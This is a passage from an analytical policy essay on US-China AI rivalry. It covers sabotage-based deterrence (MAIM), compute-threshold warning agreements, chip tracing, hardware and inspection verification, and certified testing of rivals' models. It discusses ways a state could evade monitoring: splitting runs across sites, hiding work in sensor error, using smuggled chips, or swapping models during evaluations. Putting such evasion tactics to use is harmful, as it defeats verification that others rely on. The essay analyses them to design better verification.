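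Armstrong's assumption that only the winner's safety matters fits this rivalry badly, because both countries already build and use advanced AI, and neither would stop if the other reached some milestone first. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption and find that the risk of disaster rises as the loser's precautions count for more. Each state then controls less of the total danger, so it has less reason to be careful.

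The United States and China are also not single players. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two races, one among a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers. Extra competitors make public information more dangerous. With µ and enmity both at 1, Armstrong's formula gives an average risk of 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when a market has more than a certain number of firms, they race to build artificial general intelligence even though they can expect to be worse off if they succeed. A cautious government would therefore have to restrain its own companies as well as reassure its rival.

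People may not calculate risks as the models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps. The unsafe move brought a larger immediate reward but increased the player's own risk of a setback. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent did not significantly change players' choices. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so, and those who had fallen behind also tended to choose it more often. The evidence about falling behind is tentative, since the analysis was exploratory and the effect was statistically significant in only one of its two fullest versions. The experiment did not compare players who could see their rival's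 progress with players who could not.

The models by Armstrong and Emery-Xu assume that public information is exact and that private information leaves each side knowing nothing about its rival's position. Washington and Beijing are in between, since they can already compare each other's released models, but no inspection could reduce AI progress to one exact number. If both already believe that the race is close, confirming it would probably change little. An exchange would matter more if it corrected a large mistake. Accurate figures could calm American officials who thought China was level when it was a year behind. If they had made the opposite mistake, they would learn that they were in the most dangerous kind of race.

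## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

A state that is losing a technology race can also attack the leader's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence based on this possibility, called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM no treaty limits what a state may build, but each state expects its rivals to sabotage any project that comes close to giving it dominance. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI.

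The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. MAIM relies on attacking before the rival finishes its AI, rather than on retaliating afterwards. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares it with American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme.

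### The argument step by step

MAIM concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The argument runs as follows:

1. A country that alone had superintelligence might quickly invent weapons that no rival could resist, and might even find a way to disarm a nuclear power.
2. A country that lost control of its superintelligence would endanger everyone else. Rivals therefore have reason to stop the project whether or not they expect it to work as intended.
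3. Rivals can't rely on a promise of restraint, because nobody could enforce it once one country was dominant.
4. Rivals have the means to stop the project. It would need huge data centres that are hard to put underground, and chips from a fragile supply chain, and most laboratories have weak security. A state could start by covertly interfering with a training run, move on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb the data centres.
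5. A government that expects all this has little to gain from a dash for dominance, so it holds back or negotiates.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimates the probability of each step in a version of the argument where the United States leads. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three happen. The figures are one person's guesses, but they show how an argument can be doubtful overall even if each step is more likely than not.

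### What each side has to see

A state that relies on MAIM needs to know when a rival's project is getting close to dominance, where to strike it, and whether a rival that seems to be holding back really is. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to rely on espionage at first, but they also want inspections, and they compare mutual observation to the Open Skies flights. They argue that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand this access. Inspections would help a state avoid attacking data centres that only run consumer services. They also suggest that AI systems could one day do the inspecting, which might let a host prove what it was doing without showing its secrets to foreign experts.

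The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, finds this argument circular. A state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't detect, but according to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), it would gain the means to detect it only after a threat had succeeded. It could get around this by threatening other targets until the rival let inspectors in, which would amount to blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can begin with espionage and develop into international verification. This is possible, but states would then be making threats when they knew least about each other.

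MAIM also requires each side to stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney lists measures a supporter of MAIM might therefore recommend, including data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and cybersecurity below the highest level, so that rivals can observe the projects. The same weak security would let a rival copy the model's weights. A commenter defending MAIM under an article by Peter Wildeford and Delaney accepts this and says such theft is arguably a form of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two countries.

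### Progress that rivals notice too late

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes two mistakes a state could make when monitoring a rival. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence, and recommend an attack. Or they might count the chips correctly but miss a new method that mattered more. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost much less to develop than leading American ones, and senior officials from two American administrations said they were surprised.

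A state could also have too little time to act on a correct warning. Hendrycks and Khoja think the most likely route to dominance is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help and each generation builds a better one. They cite projections that this would take months or years to produce superintelligence, while David Abecassis, one of the critics they answer, thinks it could take days or weeks. If a recursion takes six months and a rival needs two months to agree on sabotage and carry it out, the rival has four months in which to notice. If its only information is an honest declaration once a year, it has a one in three chance of finding out in time. If the recursion takes two weeks, it will finish before the rival can act, even if it is declared on the day it starts.

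Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are partly right, since governments would be tempted to attack even if nobody had proposed MAIM. But a government that has announced it will attack at a certain point is under more pressure to act on poor evidence than one that has made no such threat.

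### The missing red line

Nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, because a government can tell when missiles are on their way. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that AI development has no trigger as clear. A country could approach superintelligence in steps so small that none seemed worth starting a war over.

Hendrycks has proposed a line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. MIRI objects that AI already speeds up researchers' work and will do so increasingly, with no clear moment when people stop being involved. The line also comes so late that a state that saw a rival cross it would have little margin for error. An earlier line would be hard to define by a model's abilities, because general improvements in programming also make a model better at AI research, and developers can extend its abilities after training. MIRI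 therefore suggests basing lines on chip factories or large concentrations of compute, which a rival could monitor. This would give up some of the benefits of advanced AI and come much closer to restricting AI development.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be. Delaney similarly notes that Russian aircraft keep some distance from NATO countries, although NATO has never said exactly when it would shoot one down. In both cases, though, the forbidden act is an attack or an intrusion, whereas training a better model is normal commercial work. A company might do it without realising that a foreign government considered it a threat.

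In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, doubts that a decisive moment will come. He expects AI to advance in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, with years often passing before a discovery becomes a usable advantage. If he is right, states have less reason to carry out an attack and no obvious point at which to threaten one.

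### Sabotage that fails or escalates

Sabotage might only delay a project. Developers closely track a model's performance during training and can return to an earlier saved version if someone tampers with it. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In exercises where players represented the American and Chinese governments, each side often sabotaged the other, and both continued more slowly. Wildeford and Delaney write that a government could also disperse a training run across many sites or move it into hardened underground data centres.

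Hendrycks and Khoja respond that hardening would alert rivals to a state's intentions and take enough time and money that the state would fall behind. But if a state did finish hardening its projects against cyberattacks and other sabotage, its rivals would have worse options. *Superintelligence Strategy*'s form of deterrence would then depend on missile threats alone, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls dangerously unstable. Mazarr thinks that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

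Even limited sabotage could lead to a wider war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear retaliation. In an earlier RAND essay, which Mazarr quotes, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watched the other with near-paranoia. They also questioned why a state would stop its project under threat of sabotage, since it would lose the project either way.

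In their 2025 reply, Hendrycks and Khoja claim less for MAIM than its critics had attributed to it. They say it can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence, because mild sabotage would show a rival how seriously others took its work and steer it towards less risky methods. They hope MAIM will hold for some years, until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement. Minimal forms need no new treaty, they write, but the more stable ones include verification and enforcement. Those more stable forms would not be verification without restriction, since states would be checking compliance with a limit enforced by sabotage.

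### Hidden arming and preventive war

Political scientists have studied a more general version of this problem, preventive war, which a state starts to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) finds that peace prevails if everyone can see a state's decision to build a powerful new weapon, because the state knows its rivals would attack and so doesn't build. If the state can build in secret, it may be tempted to finish the weapon before its rivals can respond. Its rivals know this and may attack on suspicion.

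A simplified calculation shows how little suspicion it can take. Assume for now that an attack always works. A government then gains by attacking if

chance that the rival is secretly building × loss if it succeeds > cost of attacking.

If the loss is 100 and the harm to the attacker from attacking is 20, a suspicion of just over 20 per cent is enough to justify attacking. A government that attacked at that level would be wrong almost four times in five. If better weapons reduced the harm to 10, it would be wrong about nine times in ten. Debs and Monteiro similarly find that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against countries that are not arming. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Attacking a nuclear power's data centres could bring the attacker far more harm than 20, and if the harm exceeded 100, no evidence would justify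 the attack.

Imperfect monitoring can prevent this. Suppose that a state would gain as much from a successful secret project as it would lose from an attack. Once the chance of detection passes 50 per cent, the state should expect to lose more than it gains from the project, and its rivals have less reason to attack on suspicion. But the gain from superintelligence might be far larger than the loss from an attack. If it were nine times as large, monitors would have to catch more than 90 per cent of secret projects.

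The opposite worry is that seeing a coming shift in power clearly could lead a state to attack. A rising state can't credibly promise not to exploit its strength later, so a declining one may prefer to fight while it still can. Formal models of this problem usually assume that states can foresee the shift. *Peaceful Uncertainty* instead has states estimate future power from their own and their adversaries' past and present capabilities. In its model, the problem still causes wars, but fewer than the older models predict. A verified forecast that a rival would pull ahead in eighteen months could therefore remove uncertainty that had been preventing a war.

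The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of growth. Debs and Monteiro's peaceful result depends on a decision that the rival can reverse. A government could probably refrain from handing all its AI research to machines, and could let others verify this. Stopping the commercial progress of several competing companies would be much harder, and a rival shown that progress would mainly learn how long it had left.

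### Kreps on the ambiguous years

Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger comes before advanced AI arrives. In her chapter in the Kreps and colleagues collection, she describes a "pre-AGI zone" in which everyone expects a transformative technology, but nobody knows how close a rival is to building it or what that rival would do in a crisis. The longer this period lasts, she argues, the more chances governments have to misjudge each other. A faster transition could therefore be safer if the main governments and companies can follow it.

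Kreps envisions moderate transparency, in which states and companies would publish test results, show how much compute they use and disclose some facts about their models, while keeping designs and training data private. Others could check some of this by monitoring energy use and auditing hardware, without intrusive inspections. She also hopes that advanced AI would help governments forecast how a crisis might escalate, and that rivals with similar forecasts would misread each other less.

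Most of the benefit in this argument comes from transparency. Speed alone shortens the ambiguous period, but it also gives a frightened government less time to check a report before deciding whether to attack. Brundage, in the same collection, considers the pace dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety and security. The ambiguous period may also be much shorter than Kreps assumed, whatever governments do, and they would then have less time to agree on what to show each other.

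### Reassurance or a target list

Sabotage can fail, so the calculation needs one more term. A government gains by attacking if

chance that the project is close to dominance × chance that an attack stops it × loss if it succeeds > cost of attacking.

Verified progress changes the first chance, while information about sites mostly changes the second. The following table uses invented figures, with a loss of 100 and an attack that costs 20.

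| What the rival knows | Chance the project is close | Chance an attack stops it | Expected benefit of attacking | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little about progress or sites | 30% | 20% | 6 | No |
| Sites, but little about progress | 30% | 80% | 24 | Yes |
| Sites, and that the project is far from dominance | 2% | 80% | 1.6 | No |
| Sites, and that the project is close | 90% | 80% | 72 | Yes |
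| That the project is close, but it is dispersed or hardened | 90% | 20% | 18 | No |

The second row is a problem for anyone designing an exchange, because states can agree on a list of data centres much more easily than on a measure of progress. A state that shared only the list could become easier to target without seeming less threatening. In the fourth row, accurate information leads to an attack unless the project can stop before it gets that close and prove that it has stopped.

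Iran's experience partly illustrates how verification could aid sabotage. In June 2025 the United States bombed enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow that IAEA inspectors had visited for years. Western governments already knew where the plants were, so the inspections revealed little about their locations. But the inspectors' reports showed how much highly enriched uranium Iran had, which supporters of an attack could cite. After the bombing, Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors. The largest AI data centres are also hard to hide, so disclosing their addresses may add little to what satellites show. Revealing which of them houses the most advanced project, and when a decisive training run will finish, would be more dangerous.

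Two proposals from RAND address the last row of the table. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to back the promise with better intelligence, continued investment and much greater resilience, including dispersed and concealed facilities. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes making American AI harder to disrupt, and does not seek to restrict the pace of progress. Concealment would make declarations harder to check, but redundancy and hardening would not necessarily do so. Under New START, the United States could tell Russia where its missile silos were, partly because its submarines would survive an attack on the silos.

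MAIM requires projects to stay both visible and easy to disable. This arrangement may hold while each side can see that the other is far from dominance. As one side gets closer, its openness gives its rival a stronger reason to attack and a better chance of success.

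## Declaring and monitoring large training runs

Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China would warn each other of large training runs instead of threatening to sabotage them. The two governments would set a threshold in arithmetic operations. Before starting a run above it, a state would have to declare the run and accept monitoring, but it could make the run as large as it liked.

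The agreement would forbid only large training runs conducted in secret. Each country's laws would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and owners of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly controlled secretariat would compare reports of chip use with an inventory of chips, and would request access to a site if the two did not match. To work, the agreement would also need the cooperation of other countries that host advanced chips, since either state could rent computers abroad.

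### Warning instead of a limit

Daley calls warning a weaker bargain than a limit. A government that receives a warning still faces a more powerful rival, but it gains time to protect its computer networks or speed up its own research. In return, it gives up some secrecy but doesn't have to change its plans.

Both sides would want this bargain only if each valued the other's warnings more than its own secrecy. Suppose either state would lose 100 units of value if a surprise forced it into an emergency response. A trailing state that sees a 30 per cent chance of being surprised should accept if its secrecy is worth less than 30 units. A leader that puts the chance at 10 per cent should accept only if its secrecy is worth less than 10, and its secrets are probably more valuable. A leader that expects its lead to become permanent would refuse. American participation is more plausible while Chinese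 developers are close behind, because a narrow lead gives the United States more reason to fear a surprise.

### How a threshold would work

The size of a training run depends on the number of chips, their speed, the share of that speed that the developer actually uses, and the length of the run. Take 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 per cent of capacity for 90 days:

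100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

If the threshold were 2 × 10²⁶, the state would have to declare this run. The duty to declare would have to depend on the run's planned size, because the running total would not pass the threshold until the 58th day. Monitors who waited until then would have about a month's warning before the model was finished.

If methods become three times as efficient, a model with the same ability takes only about 1.0 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and the state can train it without telling anyone. If efficiency tripled over a year, the operations needed would fall below the threshold after about five months. The governments could lower the threshold by a factor of three to compensate. But a 90-day run would then reach it with about 21,000 chips instead of 64,000, so monitors would have to watch many more sites and companies.

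This erosion would do less damage to a warning system than to a limit. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the compute behind the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. If that growth continued, the largest runs would stay well above a fixed threshold, and models trained below it would mostly have abilities that both governments already knew about. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, doubt that anyone could police a fixed level of ability indefinitely. They suggest using verification to understand the newest abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

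A state could also divide a run among several sites. Four clusters of 25,000 chips would each perform about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, so the rules would have to add up the work done on the same model across sites. Scattering the chips widely is much harder. The largest successful decentralised run so far has reached only about 0.1 per cent of the scale of the leading models, according to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

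### What satellites and power lines show

A state can look for a rival's largest computing sites without permission. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, leading machines contain more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars and use as much power as a medium-sized city. Satellites can photograph the buildings, cooling equipment and electrical substations, and infrared sensors can detect their heat.

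Analysts can use a site's power supply to estimate the most computing it could do. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, a 150-megawatt supply can run no more than 100,000 chips. But newer chips do more work for the same power, so analysts have to know which chips the site uses.

Public information is incomplete. The same study listed more than 500 AI supercomputers and estimated that they made up only 10 to 20 per cent of existing capacity. Intelligence agencies presumably know of more. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to other checks, because a state could put a data centre underground, underwater or inside what looks like another kind of facility. But hiding it would require specialised contractors, any of whom might reveal it.

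### Counting the chips

Each state would next declare its large clusters and who owned them. To check the list, inspectors could follow random samples of chips from factory to destruction, using cameras and identification marks that are hard to fake. Baker and colleagues consider ownership less sensitive than records of what the chips are doing, though the list could help an attacker choose targets.

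Monitoring large training runs would be manageable partly because ownership of AI compute is concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that five American companies hold more than 70 per cent of the world's total.

A chip inventory can work much like the uranium accounts that Argentina and Brazil keep. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, cites reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but that Nvidia counted only about 86,000 among the company's equipment. The reports remain allegations, and the difference of about 50,000 does not show where the missing processors went, but an inspector could use it to decide where to start asking questions.

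American export rules already include some checks. Since January 2026, chips approved for sale to China have had to pass through an American testing laboratory first. The laboratory confirms that the chips' abilities match the export licence (CNAS, 2026), but it cannot check what the buyer does with them. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), the controls will depend on audits inside China, where the United States has little leverage. Export rules cannot compel China to consent to those audits, but an agreement could include its consent.

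### Undeclared chips

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed joint American-Chinese control of AI under what it calls Plan A. It estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that most chips sit in data centres too large to hide, and that inspectors would find the rest through customer records from Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC and others.

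Smuggling makes that estimate look optimistic for China. Epoch AI puts the computing power smuggled into the country by the end of 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on one of Nvidia's chips. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total, which implies a total of roughly 2 million. To leave only 1.5 per cent untraced, monitors could miss no more than 30,000. Even if they found every legal chip, they would still have to find about 95 per cent of the smuggled ones. Epoch AI's central assumption is that only about a quarter of the chips diverted to China have come to light.

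Customer records help least with smuggled chips, since smugglers use front companies to falsify them. Epoch AI's list of diversions includes an order for 2,400 chips, which was large enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia. Chips that China makes itself never enter American sales records, so monitors would need Chinese factory records to find them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that Huawei, even on generous assumptions, would produce only about 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

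Beijing could make tracing easier by declaring the smuggled chips, perhaps in return for an American promise not to punish the buyers. The smuggled share will also shrink as the total stock grows. But even if China's stock grew tenfold and smuggling stopped, the 660,000 already smuggled would still be about 3 per cent of it, twice the share that the AI Futures Project expects to miss.

Under the assumptions used above, 30,000 hidden chips would need about 193 days to pass the threshold of 2 × 10²⁶ operations, while 660,000 would need nine days. So even if 98.5 per cent of a country's chips were accounted for, it could still secretly pass the threshold, though slowly. A government would still have a good idea of who was ahead, because a hidden project with the other 1.5 per cent would need methods about 66 times as efficient to match a project that used all the rest. If a third of the chips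 were hidden, methods twice as efficient would be enough.

### Checking what the chips did

Monitors who know where the chips are must still find out what the chips are computing. Baker and colleagues divide this task into four checks: that each declared run took place as described, that the model or data have the properties a rule requires, that known data centres are not doing undeclared work, and that no large cluster is hidden. A warning agreement could leave out the second check. A cheat would exploit the weakest of the other three. If monitors would catch 90 per cent of false declarations and 90 per cent of undeclared jobs at known sites, but only 30 per cent of hidden clusters, the system would catch only 30 per cent of determined cheats, because they would use hidden clusters.

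They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle perform all these checks. The first uses security features inside the chips. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, which could make the chip sign a record of every job. Confidential computing could then let a monitor test those records without seeing the laboratory's code. Both sides would put encrypted data into a program they had already inspected, and it would release only the agreed result.

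Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of confidential computing, and the UK AI Security Institute has used it in a trial with Anthropic. But it would be much harder to secure on chips that a rival state physically controlled. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certificate. Engineers often can't repair such a flaw after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million Nvidia H100 chips would cost $120 billion.

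The next two layers use separate devices, which engineers could add to existing data centres. Network taps would record a random sample of the data passing between chips, and monitors would check whether the sample matched the declared run. Capturing all of this traffic would require manufacturers to redesign some of the hardware around the chips. If the traffic were encrypted, monitors could not read it unless the host shared the keys.

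Other sensors would measure power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals. Monitors would compare the readings with those expected from the declared work. They could also repeat random parts of the run on a small cluster they supplied, while the host controlled what information left the building.

Measurement error would be a serious difficulty. A 5 per cent error on the 100,000-chip run could hide about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, far below the threshold. But a country with twenty such sites could hide 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations, as much as one whole declared run. It would have to split the work among the sites, but it might not need any undeclared chips.

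| Layer | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Secure boot and early forms of confidential computing | Chips that resist tampering by the state that holds them |
| Network taps | Possibly some suitable devices | Taps that both states trust, and reliable ways to recognise a run from its traffic |
| Power and other sensors | Possibly some suitable devices | Accurate models of expected power use, sealed servers and ways to detect faked runs |
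| Whistleblower programmes | Established methods in other fields | Evidence that they work against a state that suppresses informants |
| Staff interviews | Established methods in other fields | A reliable way to tell when staff lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies with decades of experience | Evidence that other countries can check |

Baker and colleagues expect that a state could get around the three technical layers until research progresses substantially. The AI Futures Project is more optimistic and thinks suitable monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare, according to Astral Codex Ten. When the RAND study appeared, little money had gone into the problem compared with the billions that a single leading AI supercomputer costs. One funder had granted $4.1 million in 2024 for hardware that could verify its own use, and another planned to spend between $2 million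 and $10 million.

### Inspectors and insiders

Inspectors would have to visit data centres to make sure nobody had tampered with the sensors. They could also visit during construction, as IAEA inspectors do at nuclear plants, to check that the building has no hidden rooms. Baker and colleagues treat inspections for undeclared clusters as only a supplementary check, because somebody first has to identify a suspicious site.

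Staff may be a better source of evidence about secret runs. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper listed 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's Gemini paper listed 1,254. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a secret run, there would be a 94 per cent chance that at least one would report it. With 20 people, the chance would be 18 per cent. The real chances are lower, since a government would choose loyal staff and watch them.

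Monitors could make reporting safer by regularly meeting employees in person, so that an informant would not stand out. Whistleblowers and interviews need little new technology, so governments could use them sooner than the technical layers. However, AI is taking over more of the engineering work, so fewer people will need to know about a secret run. China also punishes disclosure more harshly than the United States does, so Washington might learn less from Chinese staff than Beijing would from American staff.

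### Access and espionage

Most of these checks would reveal more than whether a state is complying. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main reason states seldom control arms. An agreement has to allow enough access to catch cheating, but not so much that the other side gains a military advantage, and sometimes no level of access meets both conditions.

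In their model, a state keeps an agreement if the risk of losing its benefits outweighs what it can gain by cheating. Leaving out the lower value of future payoffs, the condition is

chance of discovery × value of the agreement ≥ chance of success × gain from success − cost of cheating.

Suppose that a secret weapons project costs 1 and has a 10 per cent chance of success, that success is worth 60 and that the agreement is worth 10. The project's expected gain is then 5 after subtracting its cost, so the chance of discovery has to be at least 50 per cent to deter it. If satellites and spies provide only 30 per cent, inspectors have to make up the difference, and the agreement fails if the access they need would let the rival plan an effective attack.

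A warning agreement is not necessarily easier to police. A state that can train any model openly has less reason to do so in secret, but the agreement is also worth less, since neither side saves the cost of racing. If success were worth only 30 and the agreement 4, the chance of discovery would still need to be 50 per cent.

Coe and Vaynman test their theory on three arms rivalries that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections although it had nothing to hide, because it feared the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses. Coe and Vaynman attribute the relative success of limits on large warships to espionage, which could verify compliance without inspectors.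 The Bismarck's undeclared 6,673 tons suggest espionage was less reliable than this explanation implies.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, examine how a technology's military and civilian uses affect agreements. According to Daley, they contrast missile silos with biotechnology, where a fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, often in a factory with unrelated trade secrets. A large AI cluster is as visible as a silo, but it can be put to many different uses, like a fermenter.

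Better technology will not necessarily make access less risky. Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) distinguishes three effects. Better satellites help because they show more without requiring access to the host's facilities. Better concealment makes things worse because inspectors then need more access. The effect of tools used inside a facility depends on whether the host can limit what they collect and check that the limit works. Open Skies cameras met both conditions. Human inspectors are harder to control, and the dust they carry out on their shoes may reveal useful information.

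AI analysis makes it especially hard for a host to know what it is giving away. Daley warns that routine reports of chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that records of breakdowns could show how reliable a country's computing is. Monitors could also keep the data and analyse it years later with better AI. A host that fears this will release less, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement can then demand stronger checks, which increase the host's fear of espionage.

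### Three inspections or seven

The 1963 test-ban dispute shows how hard it is to settle such a quarrel with technical evidence. Seismic instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have needed to visit the site. Moscow offered three visits a year and Washington demanded seven. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language.

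Suppose a country had 100 ambiguous tremors in a year, five of which were secret tests. Three randomly chosen inspections would have a 14 per cent chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 31 per cent chance. Other intelligence could have improved these odds by pointing to suspicious tremors. The calculation can't show whether a 31 per cent chance was enough.

Opponents of a ban also stressed that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method could work, but nobody knew how practical it would be to find or dig a suitable cavity and hide the work. Opponents made the assumptions most favourable to a cheat, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the risk of exposure. Daley expects similar disputes over the smallest undeclared training run that monitors must be able to detect, and how quickly they must detect it.

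### Daley's remedies

Daley's first remedy is to design monitoring that separates evidence of compliance from other secrets, in a way the host can verify. Before using a system, both sides would test how much it revealed after repeated questions, and they would limit how long anyone could keep the data. Even yes-or-no answers can together reveal a run's approximate size. If a monitor could ask whether a run exceeded a threshold, and choose a new threshold each time, ten answers would narrow the run's size to about a thousandth of the original range.

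Researchers have reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but not across a whole system that a rival state was trying to exploit. The remedy also works best for simple questions. A yes-or-no answer can show whether a state has kept to a limit or, in a warning system, whether it has declared a large run. A government that wants to know how far a rival has advanced needs details that the rival wants to protect. Rules for monitors also cannot stop intelligence agencies from combining the answers with what they learn elsewhere.

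The second remedy is for experts to test possible methods of cheating using assumptions that both sides have agreed on beforehand. The experts would disclose their funding, have others repeat the work and report a range of uncertainty. In 1963 this might have stopped each side from picking the assumptions about cavities that suited it. Some results would have to stay secret to avoid teaching anyone how to cheat, so legislators would have to trust the experts without seeing all their evidence. The experts also could not decide for legislators how much risk was acceptable.

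Daley would start joint tests before the governments commit to negotiating positions. His precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing methods later adopted in the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty. He accepts that AI would require much shorter cycles, perhaps beginning with separate national or unofficial exercises. Testing sensors jointly seems the most practical of his proposals, since governments could try them on a small cluster with no valuable models in it, although they would learn less from this about how the sensors would perform at a secret military site.

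The remaining proposals concern speed and punishment. Monitors would check runs continuously, so they could challenge a suspicious one before it finished. If they noticed an undeclared 90-day run on day 30, and the two sides spent 20 days on explanations and another 20 arranging a visit, inspectors would arrive with 20 days left. The host could use up that time by arguing over access. It could also ignore the request for an explanation, as Russia did in 2022 when Ukraine made one under the Vienna Document.

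Daley wants the penalties agreed in advance, rising from closer inspection to the loss of market access. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington rarely acts on violations because it wants to protect the agreement. The record is more mixed, since the United States answered Russia's restrictions on Open Skies flights with its own and later left the treaty. Agreed penalties could speed up a response, but evidence of a secret run would often be ambiguous. Cutting off market access would also hurt the imposing country's own companies, so a government might hesitate to do it when a breach was only probable.

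## Testing what a rival's models can do

Even if the United States knew the exact size of every Chinese training run, it would still have to guess what the resulting models could do. Testing the models would reduce that uncertainty. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider such tests a more direct measure of progress than compute. They discuss states that have agreed to develop AI slowly, but a government could learn just as much from the tests without such an agreement.

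Developers already publish their own test results, but Scher and Thiergart think these provide very little confidence. A state could understate its ability by reporting a weaker model's score as its best, or overstate it by training a model on the test questions first.

### Certified evaluation

Scher and Thiergart propose running the test in the sealed part of a chip that makes confidential computing possible. It would work roughly like this:

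1. The two governments agree on a program that will give the test, and experts from both inspect it.
2. The host supplies the model and the tester supplies the questions. Both arrive encrypted, so neither side can read the other's.
3. The sealed hardware runs the test. It also computes a hash, a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint of the model's weights and code, and signs it with a key stored in the chip.
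4. Only the score and the signed hash leave the hardware.
5. The tester compares this hash with one from the chips that run the model in everyday use.

If the hashes match, the tester knows that the host did not swap in a different model for the test. Monitors could also link the model to a declared training run by repeating parts of the run and checking that the weights match.

A hash changes completely if the host alters a single weight, so it can't show that two models are nearly the same. This is a problem because developers often modify a model between outside testing and release. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a tamper-evident record of every change, which could show that the released model differs only slightly from the tested one.

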